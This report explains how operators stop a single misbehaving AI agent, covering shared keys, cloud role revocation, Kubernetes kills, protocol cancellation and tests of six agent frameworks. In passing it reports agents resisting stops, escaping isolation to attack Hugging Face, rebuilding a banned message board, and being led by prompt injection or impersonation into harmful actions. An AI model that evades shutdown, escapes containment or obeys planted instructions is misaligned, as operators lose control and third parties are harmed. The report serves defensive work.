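# Stopping a single misbehaving AI agent: the limits of rotating shared keys and killing processes

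## What an AI agent consists of and what a stop has to achieve

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model repeatedly chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Companies use agents to answer customers, change code, update records and move money, and one company may run dozens at once. When one misbehaves, its operator usually wants to stop it and keep the rest working.

Operators commonly stop a misbehaving agent by replacing the key it uses or killing its process. Replacing the key also cuts off every other agent that shares it, and killing the process can leave actions running with unknown outcomes. Each method acts on only one of the agent's several parts, which are often on different machines and under different owners.

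### The parts of a deployed agent

The *model* chooses the agent's actions but cannot carry them out. According to *How tool use works*, a developers' guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the model only outputs a structured request naming a tool and the values to pass to it, and other software carries out the request. A *tool* is anything that software can operate for the model, such as a payment interface, a database or a command line.

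A *loop* connects the model to its tools. It sends the model the conversation so far, reads the reply, runs any tools the reply requests and adds the results to the conversation. It repeats these steps until a reply contains no tool requests. Engineers call the loop and the code around it (permission rules, logging, error handling) a *harness*. One execution of an agent on one task is a *run*, and an agent may have several runs going at once.

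The loop runs in a *process*, the operating system's unit for a running program, and a *supervisor* starts the processes and replaces any that die. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a desktop program whose supervisor restarts a dead process after a pause and stops trying after three failures in a row. Restarting is useful after a crash, but it also brings back a misbehaving agent that the operator killed deliberately, unless the operator has configured the supervisor not to restart it.

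A *credential* is a key, token or certificate that a service accepts as proof of permission. Some agents keep their credentials in the same environment as the loop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* instead describes keeping them in a vault. A separate proxy fetches them and makes the call, so the loop never handles them. The changes happen in the *outside services*, such as the payment company or the mail provider.

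All this makes it hard to say where "the agent" is. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the actor choosing an action, the user who requested the task, the software holding the credentials and the service receiving the request may all be different. Some tools run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic runs web searches and some code this way, in a loop that can perform several operations before the customer's program gets a reply.

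### One refund, from choice to commit point

The example from here on is an invented company. Twelve of its agents use one payment service through a *shared key*, so the service cannot tell which agent sent a given request. One of the twelve, the refund agent, runs as three copies that together issue 60 refunds a minute. One morning it starts issuing incorrect refunds.

Each refund is a *tool call*, a request that the agent sends to another system, and it takes this path:

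1. The model's reply names the refund tool, an order number and an amount.
2. The loop reads the reply, checks it against its permission rules and writes the call to its log.
3. The tool's code attaches the payments key and sends the request to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks the key and accepts the refund.
5. The payment service pays and sends back a confirmation.
6. The loop records the result, adds it to the conversation and calls the model again.

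The *effect* is the change in the outside world, here the money paid out. The *commit point* is the moment after which the effect goes ahead without any further permission check, which for this refund is step 4. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) instead places the commit point where the tool can no longer take the action back on its own, and *Cordon* (2026) places it where the side effect becomes durable or visible outside. For a simple refund these moments are nearly the same, but they differ when an agent schedules a payment at noon for midnight. If the service checks the key only at noon, withdrawing the key at one o'clock does not stop the payment, even though the money has not moved and the service could still cancel it.

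According to *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026), authorisation, approvals and targets can all change between an agent's proposal and the commit. A stop is one such change, and it prevents the refund only if something checks for it before the commit.

A call is *in flight* when the agent has sent it but has not yet received the result. The average number in flight is the rate of calls multiplied by the time each one takes. Each refund call takes 4 seconds, so 60 refunds a minute, or one a second, gives an average of 4 calls in flight. Each copy issues a refund every 3 seconds on average, so its calls must sometimes overlap, which is possible because one model reply can contain several requests. If the payment service accepts a refund one second after the tool sends it, then typically one of the four calls can still be refused, and the other three have passed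 the commit point without the agent having heard back. A stop at that moment interrupts both kinds of call, and the agent cannot tell them apart.

The delay before a stop takes effect usually matters more than these four calls. If an agent issues one refund a second and the operator needs five minutes to act, another 300 refunds go through.

### What can still act after one part stops

Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people interrupt machines, lists six places to halt an agentic system, from the model down to the power supply, and finds that a halt at any one of them is partial. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, reach a similar result by asking what each sign of a stop proves. Applied to the parts described above, their findings come to this:

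| What the operator stops | What can still act |
|---|---|
| The model's replies | The loop, on requests from earlier replies |
| The process running the loop | A replacement from the supervisor; commands the tools have launched; services that have received calls |
| The supervisor | Processes it has already started |
| Access to one tool | The loop, by retrying or by taking another route to the same effect |
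| The credential | Work the service has already accepted; other credentials derived from this one |

Joshi observed one of these gaps directly in the desktop program's one-shot mode. In all three trials, a keyboard interrupt during a 30-second command immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. The test was small and covered only one program, but it shows that a program can report a stop half a minute before the work ends, even on a single machine.

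When a task runs across several machines, the gap can remain after every check the operator is likely to make. Zhu and Wang describe a task that puts a message in a durable queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The controller then receives confirmation that the cancellation succeeded, revokes the token that started the task and sees the local process exit. All three signals are accurate, but a remote worker can still take the message from the queue and turn the reservation into a real effect.

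Closing the connection does not always stop an agent either. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools, removed sessions in its July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request is now independent and includes the client's identity. An operator has no protocol session to end, and must instead block the requests or revoke the permission behind them.

### Four tests for a stop

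A precise stop has to pass four tests:

1. *No further effects.* Once the operator has word that the agent has stopped, none of its effects lands.
2. *Others undisturbed.* Every other agent keeps its access and its running work.
3. *State preserved.* The stopped agent's conversation, plan and working files survive.
4. *Known record.* The operator can list what the agent did, and can name any call whose outcome is still uncertain.

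What happens to the four refunds in flight depends on how the test on further effects is worded. Joshi requires that no tool starts and no new request goes to the model after a stop, but lets a running call finish. Khan's stricter rule is that no further effect of the run lands after the caller observes the stop. Under that rule, a refund that goes through after the operator has read "stopped" is a failure, called an *orphaned effect* here. Meeting the rule requires either blocking the calls before they commit or withholding the word "stopped" until every open call has settled. Waiting is practical when calls take 4 seconds, but useless when the agent has scheduled work for next week. Neither method recovers money that the payment service has already paid out.

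An operator can stop one agent without disturbing the others only if the operator can tell them apart. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises responders to revoke the narrowest affected authority, but they can do that only where narrow authority exists. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The payments company has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its twelve agents share one key. Zhu and Wang add a harder case, in which one worker serves two tasks at once under separate permissions. Deleting the worker destroys valid work, but leaving it alone may let the stopped task continue under the other task's permission, so the operator has to stop the task without deleting the worker.

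State matters both as evidence and as unfinished work. When Anthropic first built its hosted agent service, the loop, the log and the working files shared one container, and if the container failed, the session was lost. Anthropic later moved the log outside, so that a fresh copy of the loop can read it and resume from the last event. An abrupt stop now loses much less work, but it is also easier to resume work that the operator wanted to end. Joshi warns that a marker left for crash recovery can survive a deliberate stop, so that a restart continues the work the person had stopped. Preserved state should therefore stay inactive until someone releases it. The agent also should not carry out its own stop. In one case that Perez reports, a stranger changed his display name to match the owner's and gave instructions to an agent, which then shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over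 its administrative privileges.

A known record is the test that the operator may be unable to pass alone. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) states that, over an unreliable connection, the calling program cannot learn within a bounded time whether an effect took place. Only the receiving service can settle it, for example by answering a query about the refund's status. The agent's side can write each call to the log before the tool starts, as Joshi requires, so that the operator can at least identify the uncertain calls. Zhu and Wang apply the same caution to the stop as a whole. Their protocol has three possible verdicts (stopped, not stopped, indeterminate), and it never treats missing evidence as success after a timeout.

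OpenAI says such a record should contain at least who started the work, which agent did it and for what task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the effect. When agents share a key, the payment service's own list doesn't identify the agent behind each entry, so the operator has to match that list against the agents' logs.

The tests can conflict. Cutting the power halts a local process immediately, but it may corrupt the logs, as Perez notes. Letting the refund agent finish its current work gives a cleaner record, but the agent issues one wrong refund a second until it finishes.

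### Why the cause matters

Wrong refunds can have at least four causes, and a stop that suits one may do nothing about another.

The simplest case is a bug. Joshi lists a fault in which one path through the code skips the step counter, so a run never reaches its limit. A similar fault could make the refund agent pay the same order repeatedly. The operator needs to halt all three copies, because they share the code, and keep the supervisor from starting a fourth. No attacker is involved and the key is still safe, so replacing it would interrupt eleven healthy agents unnecessarily.

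Planted instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection, reach the agent through something it reads, such as a customer's message telling it to approve every claim. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the authority of the human user. If the text is in one conversation, only the run that read it needs to stop. If it has entered a shared document or the agent's long-term memory, every copy of the agent is suspect, and resuming faithfully from the log restores the planted text. The credential may also be at risk. In Anthropic's original single-container design, an injection only had to get the model to read its own environment to obtain the tokens stored there.

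Sometimes an agent misbehaves because the model makes a bad choice, even though the code is correct and there is no intruder. Perez argues that the common form is drift, in which an agent takes one sensible-looking step after another until it does something it should not. Outright resistance to being stopped seems less common. Perez cites a benchmark of realistic, benign scenarios in which the rate of resistance was roughly 16%, compared with 79% to 97% in dilemmas that researchers had built to provoke misbehaviour. But agents do get around barriers. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Of these, 700 compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the model's choices are the cause, restarting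 with the same model and instructions is likely to repeat the trouble, and the stop has to rely on controls that the agent cannot alter.

If a thief has copied the payments key, the false refunds may not be coming from the refund agent. The thief can send them from any computer, so killing all three copies of the agent would end the legitimate refunds and leave the false ones running. The operator has to revoke the key itself, even if that disrupts the other agents that use it.

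At first the operator sees only a list of wrong refunds made with one key, which looks the same in all four cases. Comparing that list with the agents' logs quickly narrows the possibilities. If the payment service lists refunds that none of the twelve agents requested, someone else probably has the key. If every refund matches a call in the refund agent's log, the key may still have leaked, but the operator's immediate job is to stop three copies of one program and settle about four open calls.

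## What happens when a key shared by several agents is rotated

Once the payments company has traced the wrong refunds to its refund agent, replacing the payments key is often the quickest way to intervene, because one person can do it on the payment service's website without touching the machines that run the agents. *Rotation* means creating a new credential and disabling the old one, and *revocation* means declaring a credential invalid before it expires. Either one disables the key for the refund agent and the eleven other agents that share it.

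### Why the payment service cannot single out one agent

When a request arrives, the payment service looks up the attached key to find which account owns it and which actions it permits, then accepts or refuses the request. The lookup doesn't identify the agent that sent the request, so the company can block the key for all twelve agents that share it, but not for just one.

Rate limits on a shared key have the same problem. If the operator caps requests per minute to slow the refund agent, the cap counts requests from all twelve agents. The refund agent sends one request a second, so it can use up a low allowance early in each minute, after which the healthy agents' requests are refused.

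Some services let the owner change what a key can do. The operator could then block refunds on the shared key while still allowing charges and balance checks. This avoids disrupting the healthy agents only if none of them issues refunds, and it doesn't help when the fault is in an action that all twelve agents need.

The service's records do not show which agent sent a request either. An agent can label each request with its name, which helps in sorting the records later, but any program that holds the key can send any label, so a faulty agent or a thief can appear under another agent's name. Network addresses are harder to fake and may distinguish the company's traffic from a thief's. They are less useful for telling the agents apart, because programs in one company often reach the internet through the same few addresses.

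### Sharing that is harder to see

Sharing is obvious when someone has pasted one key into twelve configuration files, but it is harder to notice with a *service account*, an account that an organisation creates for software instead of a person. Several agents may log in to the same account and each get their own token, which makes their credentials look separate. But the permissions belong to the account, so disabling it cuts off all of the agents, along with any ordinary programs that use it.

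Agents also use the logins of the people they work for. The records then attribute the agent's actions to the employee, and disabling the login locks out the employee and every other agent using it. *AI agent governance has an off switch problem* (Zorz, 2026) reports that most companies in a November survey allowed this. Most also used three or more sign-in methods at once, so one agent can appear under a different identity in each system. Disabling one of those identities stops the agent in only some of the systems it uses.

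Cloud platforms also have *roles*, which are sets of permissions that many programs can take on for a limited time, called a session. Each program gets its own temporary credentials, but a change to the role's permissions affects every program using the role.

### How common sharing is

*More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) provides the most direct figures. It reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals, conducted in January 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Of their organisations, 43% relied on shared service accounts for agents, 31% let agents operate under human identities, and 52% used workload identities, which belong to a piece of software. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many organisations use more than one of these methods. They also count organisations rather than agents, so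 a company with one shared account among a hundred agents counts the same as a company whose agents all use shared accounts.

Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, so it had an interest in finding a problem. The survey's 43% is still more modest than JetStream's claim that most enterprises run every agent on a shared secret. JetStream offers no data for that claim, which appears in *Stop One Agent. Not Your AI*, an advertisement for its product that switches off single agents.

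The alliance also asked how organisations contain agents. The most common answer, at 49%, was disabling identities or revoking tokens, while 42% reported terminating the computing environment in which the agent runs and 33% reported changing access policies in real time. Revoking an identity interrupts healthy agents if they share it, but the published figures do not show how many of the organisations that revoke identities also share them.

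The survey that Zorz describes, which the platform Gather ran for the company NewCore, covered 214 leaders. Two in three could not cut an agent off in a single move. That is weaker evidence of sharing than it may seem, because an agent with its own key in each of six systems also takes six moves to stop. Companies that named an owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have a one-move switch, though the survey could not establish which came first. NewCore's chief executive sees a link with sharing: "you can't put a name on a shared API key". (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.)

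Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025) has by far the largest sample, over 5,700 developers, architects and executives, but it measured what respondents worried about rather than what they did. Postman, which sells tools for building APIs, found that 51% of developers worried about unauthorised or excessive calls from agents and 46% about AI systems sharing or leaking credentials. The report gives no figure for how many agents share a key.

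### Revoking a cloud role's sessions

An emergency control for roles in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, can be too broad and too weak at once. Suppose the payments company's twelve agents also read customer files on AWS under a single role. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, choosing "Revoke active sessions" attaches a policy named AWSRevokeOlderSessions to the role. The policy denies every action to anyone whose session began before a cutoff time. AWS sets the cutoff about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that start while the policy is still spreading through its systems.

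If the operator revokes sessions at 10:00:00, all twelve agents lose access, and AWS warns that users may lose unsaved work. The policy doesn't apply to a session that starts at 10:01, whoever starts it. If the refund agent's code requests a new session after a refusal, the agent can regain access within about a minute. Revoking again moves the cutoff forward, but it also interrupts all twelve agents again.

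Some healthy agents may take longer to regain access than the faulty one. AWS's command-line tool stores credentials until they expire, so an agent that uses it may stay locked out until someone deletes the stored copy.

AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* describes narrower policies that block a particular session without affecting the role's other sessions. The operator can identify the session by its name or by its *source identity*, a label that the program starting the session can attach. The session name can change when a program uses one role to take on another, but the source identity cannot change once set and carries over into the next role. A denial based on source identity needs no cut-off time, so it also blocks later sessions with the same label.

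This works only if the company set the labels before the agent misbehaved. Something other than the agent should assign them, because an agent that can choose its own label can return under a new one. If all three copies of the refund agent carry the source identity "refund-agent", one policy blocks all three, though it may not take effect for a few minutes. If nobody set a source identity and the session names are uninformative, the operator has to interrupt all twelve agents.

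### The four steps of a rotation

An ordinary key has no sessions to pick out, so the operator has to replace it for everyone:

1. *Create.* The operator obtains a second key from the payment service. Both keys now work.
2. *Distribute.* The operator puts the new key where the agents can get it, usually in a *secret store*, a service that holds keys and releases them to programs with permission to read them.
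3. *Switch.* Each agent starts using the new key. An agent that reads the store before every call switches at once, but one that reads the key only when its process starts has to restart first.
4. *Disable.* The operator turns off the old key, ideally after the payment service's records show that nobody is using it any more.

Sharing a key makes the last check much less useful, because the records may show that requests still arrive with the old key but not which agent sends them. The sender could be a healthy agent that has not restarted, or it could be the refund agent.

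Many companies rarely practise these steps. A SANS Institute survey reported in SC Media's *Survey* found that 92% of firms do not rotate machine secrets on a standard 90-day cycle. In the Cloud Security Alliance's sample, a third of organisations did not know how often their agents' credentials changed. An emergency may therefore be the first time in months that anyone finds out which agents need a restart or keep a copy of the key elsewhere.

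### Overlap or outage

The operator has to choose when to disable the old key. Keeping both keys valid until every healthy agent has switched avoids an outage, but it also lets the refund agent keep working with the old key. Disabling the old key right away stops the refund agent and every other agent still using it.

If each of the eleven healthy agents needs 20 minutes to get the new key, and the refund agent never gets it, disabling the old key immediately loses 11 × 20 = 220 agent-minutes of work. Keeping the old key valid for those 20 minutes avoids that loss, but lets the refund agent issue another 1,200 wrong refunds at 60 a minute.

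Each minute of delay causes 11 idle agent-minutes without the overlap, or 60 wrong refunds with it. The overlap is therefore better only if one idle agent-minute costs the company more than about five and a half wrong refunds. That is unlikely for an agent that sends reminders overnight, but possible for one that approves purchases at a busy checkout. Distributing the new key faster reduces both losses in proportion, so it does not change which option is cheaper.

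Uneven delays do change the trade-off. Suppose ten healthy agents get the new key in 5 minutes and an eleventh takes 50. Disabling the old key immediately leaves them idle for a total of 100 agent-minutes. Keeping both keys active until every healthy agent has switched avoids that idle time, but it takes 50 minutes and lets through 3,000 wrong refunds. The operator could instead disable the old key after 5 minutes, accepting 300 wrong refunds and one agent idle for 45 minutes. To do that, the operator has to know which agents have switched, and that information is likely to be only in the agents' own logs.

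The 220 agent-minutes include only waiting time. A healthy agent that loses its key halfway through a task may already have reserved goods for which it can no longer charge. It receives the refusal as a tool result and, depending on its model's output, might retry, tell the customer that the payment failed, or look for another way to take the money. Some of these actions create work that remains after the new key arrives.

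### When the faulty agent gets the new key

The refund agent has not had the new key so far, but an ordinary rotation does not withhold it. The secret store exists to deliver the current key to every program entitled to it, and the refund agent is still entitled. If the agent reads the store before each call, it switches to the new key along with the healthy agents, or even before them. The rotation then causes an interruption without stopping the wrong refunds.

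Killing the three copies first may not help. If the supervisor starts replacements, they read the new key from the store at startup, while healthy agents that have been running for days may still hold the old one.

The operator should therefore withdraw the refund agent's permission to read the store before putting the new key there, and check for other ways the agent could get the new key, such as a file that several agents can read. The refund agent still has its copy of the old key, so the wrong refunds continue until the operator disables that key. After that, the refund agent has no working key, and each healthy agent can work again once it has switched to the new key.

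This order works only if the store can distinguish the refund agent from the others. If all twelve agents read the store under one service account, the operator again cannot block one agent without blocking the other eleven.

### What a rotation can miss

A single payments key is easy to find, but when an incident affects many credentials, the operator can overlook some. This happened at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, after an intruder obtained a set of its credentials in October 2023 by breaching Okta, which manages logins for other companies. Cloudflare meant to rotate all of them, but *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) reports that it missed one service token and three service accounts, out of thousands, because staff wrongly believed they were unused. Disabling unused credentials would have interrupted nobody, so that belief was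 a poor reason to leave the four active.

The attacker began probing Cloudflare's systems on 14 November and entered its internal wiki and bug tracker the next day. On 16 November the attacker used one of the service accounts to create a fake employee account, to keep access if Cloudflare disabled the service account. Cloudflare disabled the service account on 23 November, 35 minutes after an automated alert, and needed another 48 minutes to find and disable the fake account. The attacker had also installed remote-control software, which Cloudflare removed the following day. Cloudflare then rotated all of its more than 5,000 production credentials.

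The attacker was probably working for a state, and no AI agent was involved. But an agent whose key lets it create accounts or further keys could leave the same kind of access behind. Rotating the original key does not remove that access, so the operator has to look for it separately.

### Revoking every customer's tokens: Salesloft Drift

The largest recent example of a broad revocation involved tokens that were already separate for each customer. Drift, owned by the sales software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to question potential customers. Many of these companies had connected Drift to their customer databases at Salesforce, and each had given Drift tokens for its own account. Drift held all these tokens, and a thief reached them there.

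According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thief got into Drift's AWS environment, obtained the tokens and used them to copy data from customers' Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August 2025. Salesforce said the thief may have accessed the data of "a small number of customers", while Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, puts the total across all of Drift's connections at more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Every customer that had connected Drift to Salesforce lost the connection, even if the thief had not used its token, and had to log in again to restore it.

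Salesloft reported on 6 September that the tokens had come from Drift's own environment. It had asked customers to reconnect more than two weeks earlier, so those who did so promptly were probably giving new tokens to a system that nobody had yet secured. Salesloft saw no sign of further theft, but the risk is similar to that of a secret store that sends the new key to the faulty agent.

Salesforce then widened the stop. At 04:09 UTC on 28 August it disabled the Drift connection entirely, which prevented customers from reconnecting. About 15 hours later it announced that it had also cut off all other Salesloft products, although Salesloft had found no malicious activity in them. It restored those on 7 September but left Drift disabled. Salesloft itself took Drift offline from 5 to 16 September. In 2026, according to Salesforce's *Security Advisory*, Salesforce took the same measure against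 an app called Klue Battlecards, disabling its connection for every organisation using it.

Larsen and colleagues report that the thief also used Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google could be more selective in revoking tokens because they were separate. It identified the affected users and revoked only the tokens involved. It still disabled the connection between Drift and Workspace for everyone during the investigation, while investigators did not know how far the theft went.

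Salesloft could invalidate the affected tokens together by rotating the keys it managed centrally, but customers who had connected Drift to other services with API keys had to revoke those keys themselves, service by service. Salesloft also published the network addresses that Drift uses so that companies whose software connects to Drift could look for misuse. It told them to treat any successful connection with a Drift token from another address as suspect, because nobody could tell from the token alone whether Drift or the thief had sent a request.

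Salesloft's own AI agents, which the theft had not affected, kept running after losing the Salesforce connection. Four of them, including one that researches accounts and one that personalises emails, used customer data copied before the cut, along with newer activity and web data. A fifth summarised deals from the last copy. Both companies' systems ran separately while the connection was down, and Salesloft's staff had to reconcile the data with each customer before restoring it.

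## What keeps running after an agent's process is killed

Killing the refund agent's three processes does not affect the payments key, so the other eleven agents keep working. But by then the agent may have started work elsewhere, and the supervisor may start a replacement.

### The grace period before a forced kill

Linux and similar operating systems have two main signals for ending a process. TERM requests that the program exit, but the program can finish what it is doing first or ignore the signal. KILL ends the process immediately, and the program cannot ignore it.

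Suppose the payments company runs its agents on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts and supervises programs across many machines. Each copy of the refund agent runs in a *pod*, a unit of one or more containers. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle* describes what happens when an operator deletes a pod:

1. Kubernetes marks the pod as terminating and starts a countdown, the *grace period*, which lasts 30 seconds by default.
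2. If the developers have set up a command to run before shutdown, Kubernetes runs it inside the container.
3. Kubernetes sends TERM to the main process in each container.
4. When the countdown ends, Kubernetes sends KILL to every process still running in the pod.
5. Kubernetes deletes its record of the pod.

A well-written harness uses the grace period to stop calling the model, wait for open tool calls to finish and log their results. Refund calls take 4 seconds, so 30 seconds is plenty. But a harness that ignores TERM can keep working until KILL arrives, and the three copies, which together issue one refund a second, can issue another 30 in that time. The wait can also be longer than 30 seconds, because the full grace period starts again if the Kubernetes program that manages pods on that machine restarts during the countdown.

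The operator can shorten the grace period, but then the agent has less time to complete its log. An immediate KILL usually stops none of the four or so refunds in flight, because even the requests that the payment service has not yet accepted have already left the machine, and most services don't check whether the sender is still running. The customers get their money, but the agent's log shows the calls without results.

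### Copies and replacements

If an operator kills one of the refund agent's three copies, the other two keep issuing refunds and Kubernetes soon starts a replacement. The operator sets how many copies should exist, and a controller creates pods from a template to match that number. The number and the template are both part of what Kubernetes calls the desired state. Deleting a pod changes neither, so the controller creates another.

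The controller stops counting a pod as soon as its shutdown begins, so the replacement can start while the old copy is still in its grace period. If the operator deletes all three pods and the old copies ignore TERM, six copies may issue refunds for up to 30 seconds. To avoid this, the operator should set the desired number of copies to zero. The controller then shuts down the existing pods without replacing them.

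If an operator kills the process inside a container without deleting the pod, Kubernetes may also restart the container, depending on the pod's restart policy. The delay before a restart begins at 10 seconds and doubles each time, up to five minutes by default. An operator who checks during the delay may see nothing running and conclude that the kill worked.

A stop is harder to confirm when Kubernetes loses contact with a machine. *Debugging Forever Terminating Pods in Kubernetes* (gangmuk, 2025) describes a pod serving a language model on a machine that had stopped responding. Kubernetes had already created a replacement on a healthy machine, but the old pod stayed in the terminating state. When the engineers tried to delete it by hand, the command printed "deleted" and then hung.

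An operator in that position may be tempted to force the deletion, which removes the pod from Kubernetes' records immediately, without confirmation from the machine. Kubernetes warns that the program "may continue to run on the cluster indefinitely". If it did, the operator would see no refund agent while the refunds continued. Kubernetes' *Force Delete StatefulSet Pods* adds a warning about programs that rely on having at most one copy under a given name, because a forced deletion can leave two.

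New agents can also resume an old activity without a supervisor restoring the original agents. *AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI halted the July experiments in which its agents had built a shared message board, newly started agents built another within two days.

### Work that has left the process

Even after every copy has gone, with no replacement, several kinds of work can continue:

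- *Child processes.* On an ordinary machine, a command can outlive the agent that launched it. Kubernetes' final KILL covers every process in the pod, but not a command that the agent started on another machine.
- *Sub-agents.* An agent can give part of its task to another agent, which has its own process and may belong to another company.
- *Queued jobs.* If the refund agent puts refunds in a queue for separate workers to pay, the workers keep paying until the queue is empty.
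- *Timers and triggers.* A job scheduled for midnight runs at midnight. A *webhook*, an arrangement by which one service calls another when something happens, also stays in place until someone removes it.
- *Accepted requests.* A remote service can keep processing a large export or a bank transfer after the agent that requested it has gone.

How much a cancellation can prevent depends on how far the task has progressed. Zhu and Wang note that an operator can often discard a task that an agent has only proposed. Once a service accepts the task, it may persist in a queue, and once it is running, it may already have passed credentials to others. A nearly finished task may complete before the cancellation arrives.

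Zhu and Wang also tested late effects in a simulation without real outside services. An effect that a task had already scheduled still occurred in two runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in a third where it only withdrew the task's authority at the source. The effect did not occur in two runs where it was also blocked at the receiving end.

### Why cancellation is a request in MCP and A2A

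In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the agent's side is the *client* and the tool's side is the *server*. Over a web connection, the client cancels a request by closing the stream on which it expects the reply. The server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation, so killing an agent's process normally cancels its open requests too. A server on the same machine may instead communicate through its standard input and output. The client then has to send a cancellation notice, which it can't do once the operator has killed it.

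Even if a cancellation notice reaches the server, the work may continue. Under the Model Context Protocol, the server *should* stop processing the request and send no reply, but in technical standards "should" allows exceptions, unlike "must". The protocol also lets the server ignore the notice if it has finished the work or if the request cannot be cancelled, as with a refund that a bank has already accepted.

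Whether the work stops early often depends on the tool's code. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation*, a guide to its official toolkit for the Ruby programming language, explains that the toolkit gives a tool a marker to check from time to time rather than forcibly ending it. A tool that never checks the marker runs to the end. If the tool finishes after the cancellation, the server withholds its reply, so the agent gets no response whether the refund stopped or went through.

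A timeout leaves the same uncertainty. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a client that has waited too long should cancel the request and stop waiting. "Timed out" in an agent's log therefore means only that the agent stopped waiting, and the refund may still have succeeded.

Long jobs are harder to stop by killing the agent. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a server can answer a tool call with a task identifier and keep working while the client checks back for the result. If the client supports this, the server decides which calls to handle this way. If the operator kills the agent between two checks, there may be no open connection to close, in which case the server receives no cancellation.

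In the Model Context Protocol, a client can ask the server to cancel a task, but the server's empty acknowledgement confirms only that it received the request. Cancellation is cooperative, so the task may still finish normally. The operator should therefore keep checking the task until the server reports a final status, which requires a copy of the task's identifier outside the agent.

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a protocol that agents use to assign tasks to other agents. Zhu and Wang report that its specification also describes cancellation as an attempt and does not guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. Zhan and colleagues add that A2A cancels tasks individually, so an operator who wants to end everything the refund agent delegated has to find each task. Zhu and Wang consider cooperative cancellation necessary because remote work may already have passed a point of no return when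 the request arrives.

### Testing the stop controls in agent frameworks

One process can host several runs, so an operator may want to stop a single run without killing the process. Agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents, let the operator cancel a run, set a timeout or require a person's approval before a sensitive action.

In July 2026, Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks. The six represent five independent designs, because LangGraph.js is a JavaScript version of LangGraph. The main tests used no AI model, because the controls belong to the framework and a model would only have added randomness. Each test was a very small workflow built from ordinary functions, and a log entry stood in for the effect.

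Khan set the rule for counting a violation before running each test:

- *Cancellation.* The caller sees that the run has been cancelled, and the effect lands afterwards.
- *Timeout.* The caller receives a timeout, and the effect lands afterwards.
- *Approval pause.* A parallel action takes effect while the run is waiting for approval.
- *Replay.* An effect from before the pause happens a second time when the run resumes.

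Each framework failed at least one test, and every result was the same in at least three separate computing environments:

| Framework | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout | Parallel effect during an approval pause | Repeated effect on resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
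| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | Before the late timeout report | No approval control before actions | No result |

LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no timeout of their own for a run, so Khan tested a deadline set by the surrounding program. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the late work had finished and taken effect, so the caller waited past the deadline. OpenAI's framework did not allow a timeout on a kind of tool that it could not interrupt. This is less convenient for the developer, but it avoids offering a timeout that would not stop the tool.

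### How a cancelled run can still pay a refund

The cancellation failures in the five Python frameworks came from *threads*, separate sequences of instructions within one process. These frameworks can run many tasks on one thread by switching between them. A task pauses whenever it has to wait, and the framework can cancel it at that point.

A tool such as a payment library might block until the bank responds, which would hold up every other task. The framework therefore runs it in a separate worker thread. If the operator cancels the run, the framework stops waiting for that thread and reports the cancellation. Python has no safe way to force a thread to stop, so the thread keeps running and pays the refund.

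Cancellation worked in the three Python frameworks where Khan tried a version of the tool that yielded control. In LangGraph.js, cancellation failed even with that version, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a *promise*, an object representing a result that has yet to arrive. Whether cancellation works can therefore depend on how a developer wrote one tool and in which language, and the operator is unlikely to know either during an incident. Killing the whole process would end its worker threads, but also every other run in that process.

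### How an action gets past an approval pause

Suppose the refund agent's model outputs two tool calls in one reply: a refund that needs approval, and an email telling the customer that the money is on its way. The framework starts both in parallel. It pauses the refund, but the email goes out before the operator decides. If the operator rejects the refund, the customer has already been told to expect the money.

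All five frameworks with an approval control behaved this way. A faster decision would not help, because the parallel action finishes before the framework returns control to the program that delivers the decision. Khan tested five pause lengths in LangGraph, from zero to two seconds, with 20 trials each, and the parallel action took effect every time. In another demonstration, a real web request reached its destination about half a second before a scripted rejection.

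Khan generated 1,000 random workflows and ran them in LangGraph to check that the small hand-written tests were not a special case. Each workflow had three to eight steps, including one approval request and one to three actions with effects. LangGraph works in rounds. It starts every step that is ready, then waits for all of them to finish before starting the next round. All 577 actions in the same round as the approval request took effect during the pause for approval. None of the 331 parallel actions due in later rounds did, nor did any of the 363 actions that depended on the approval.

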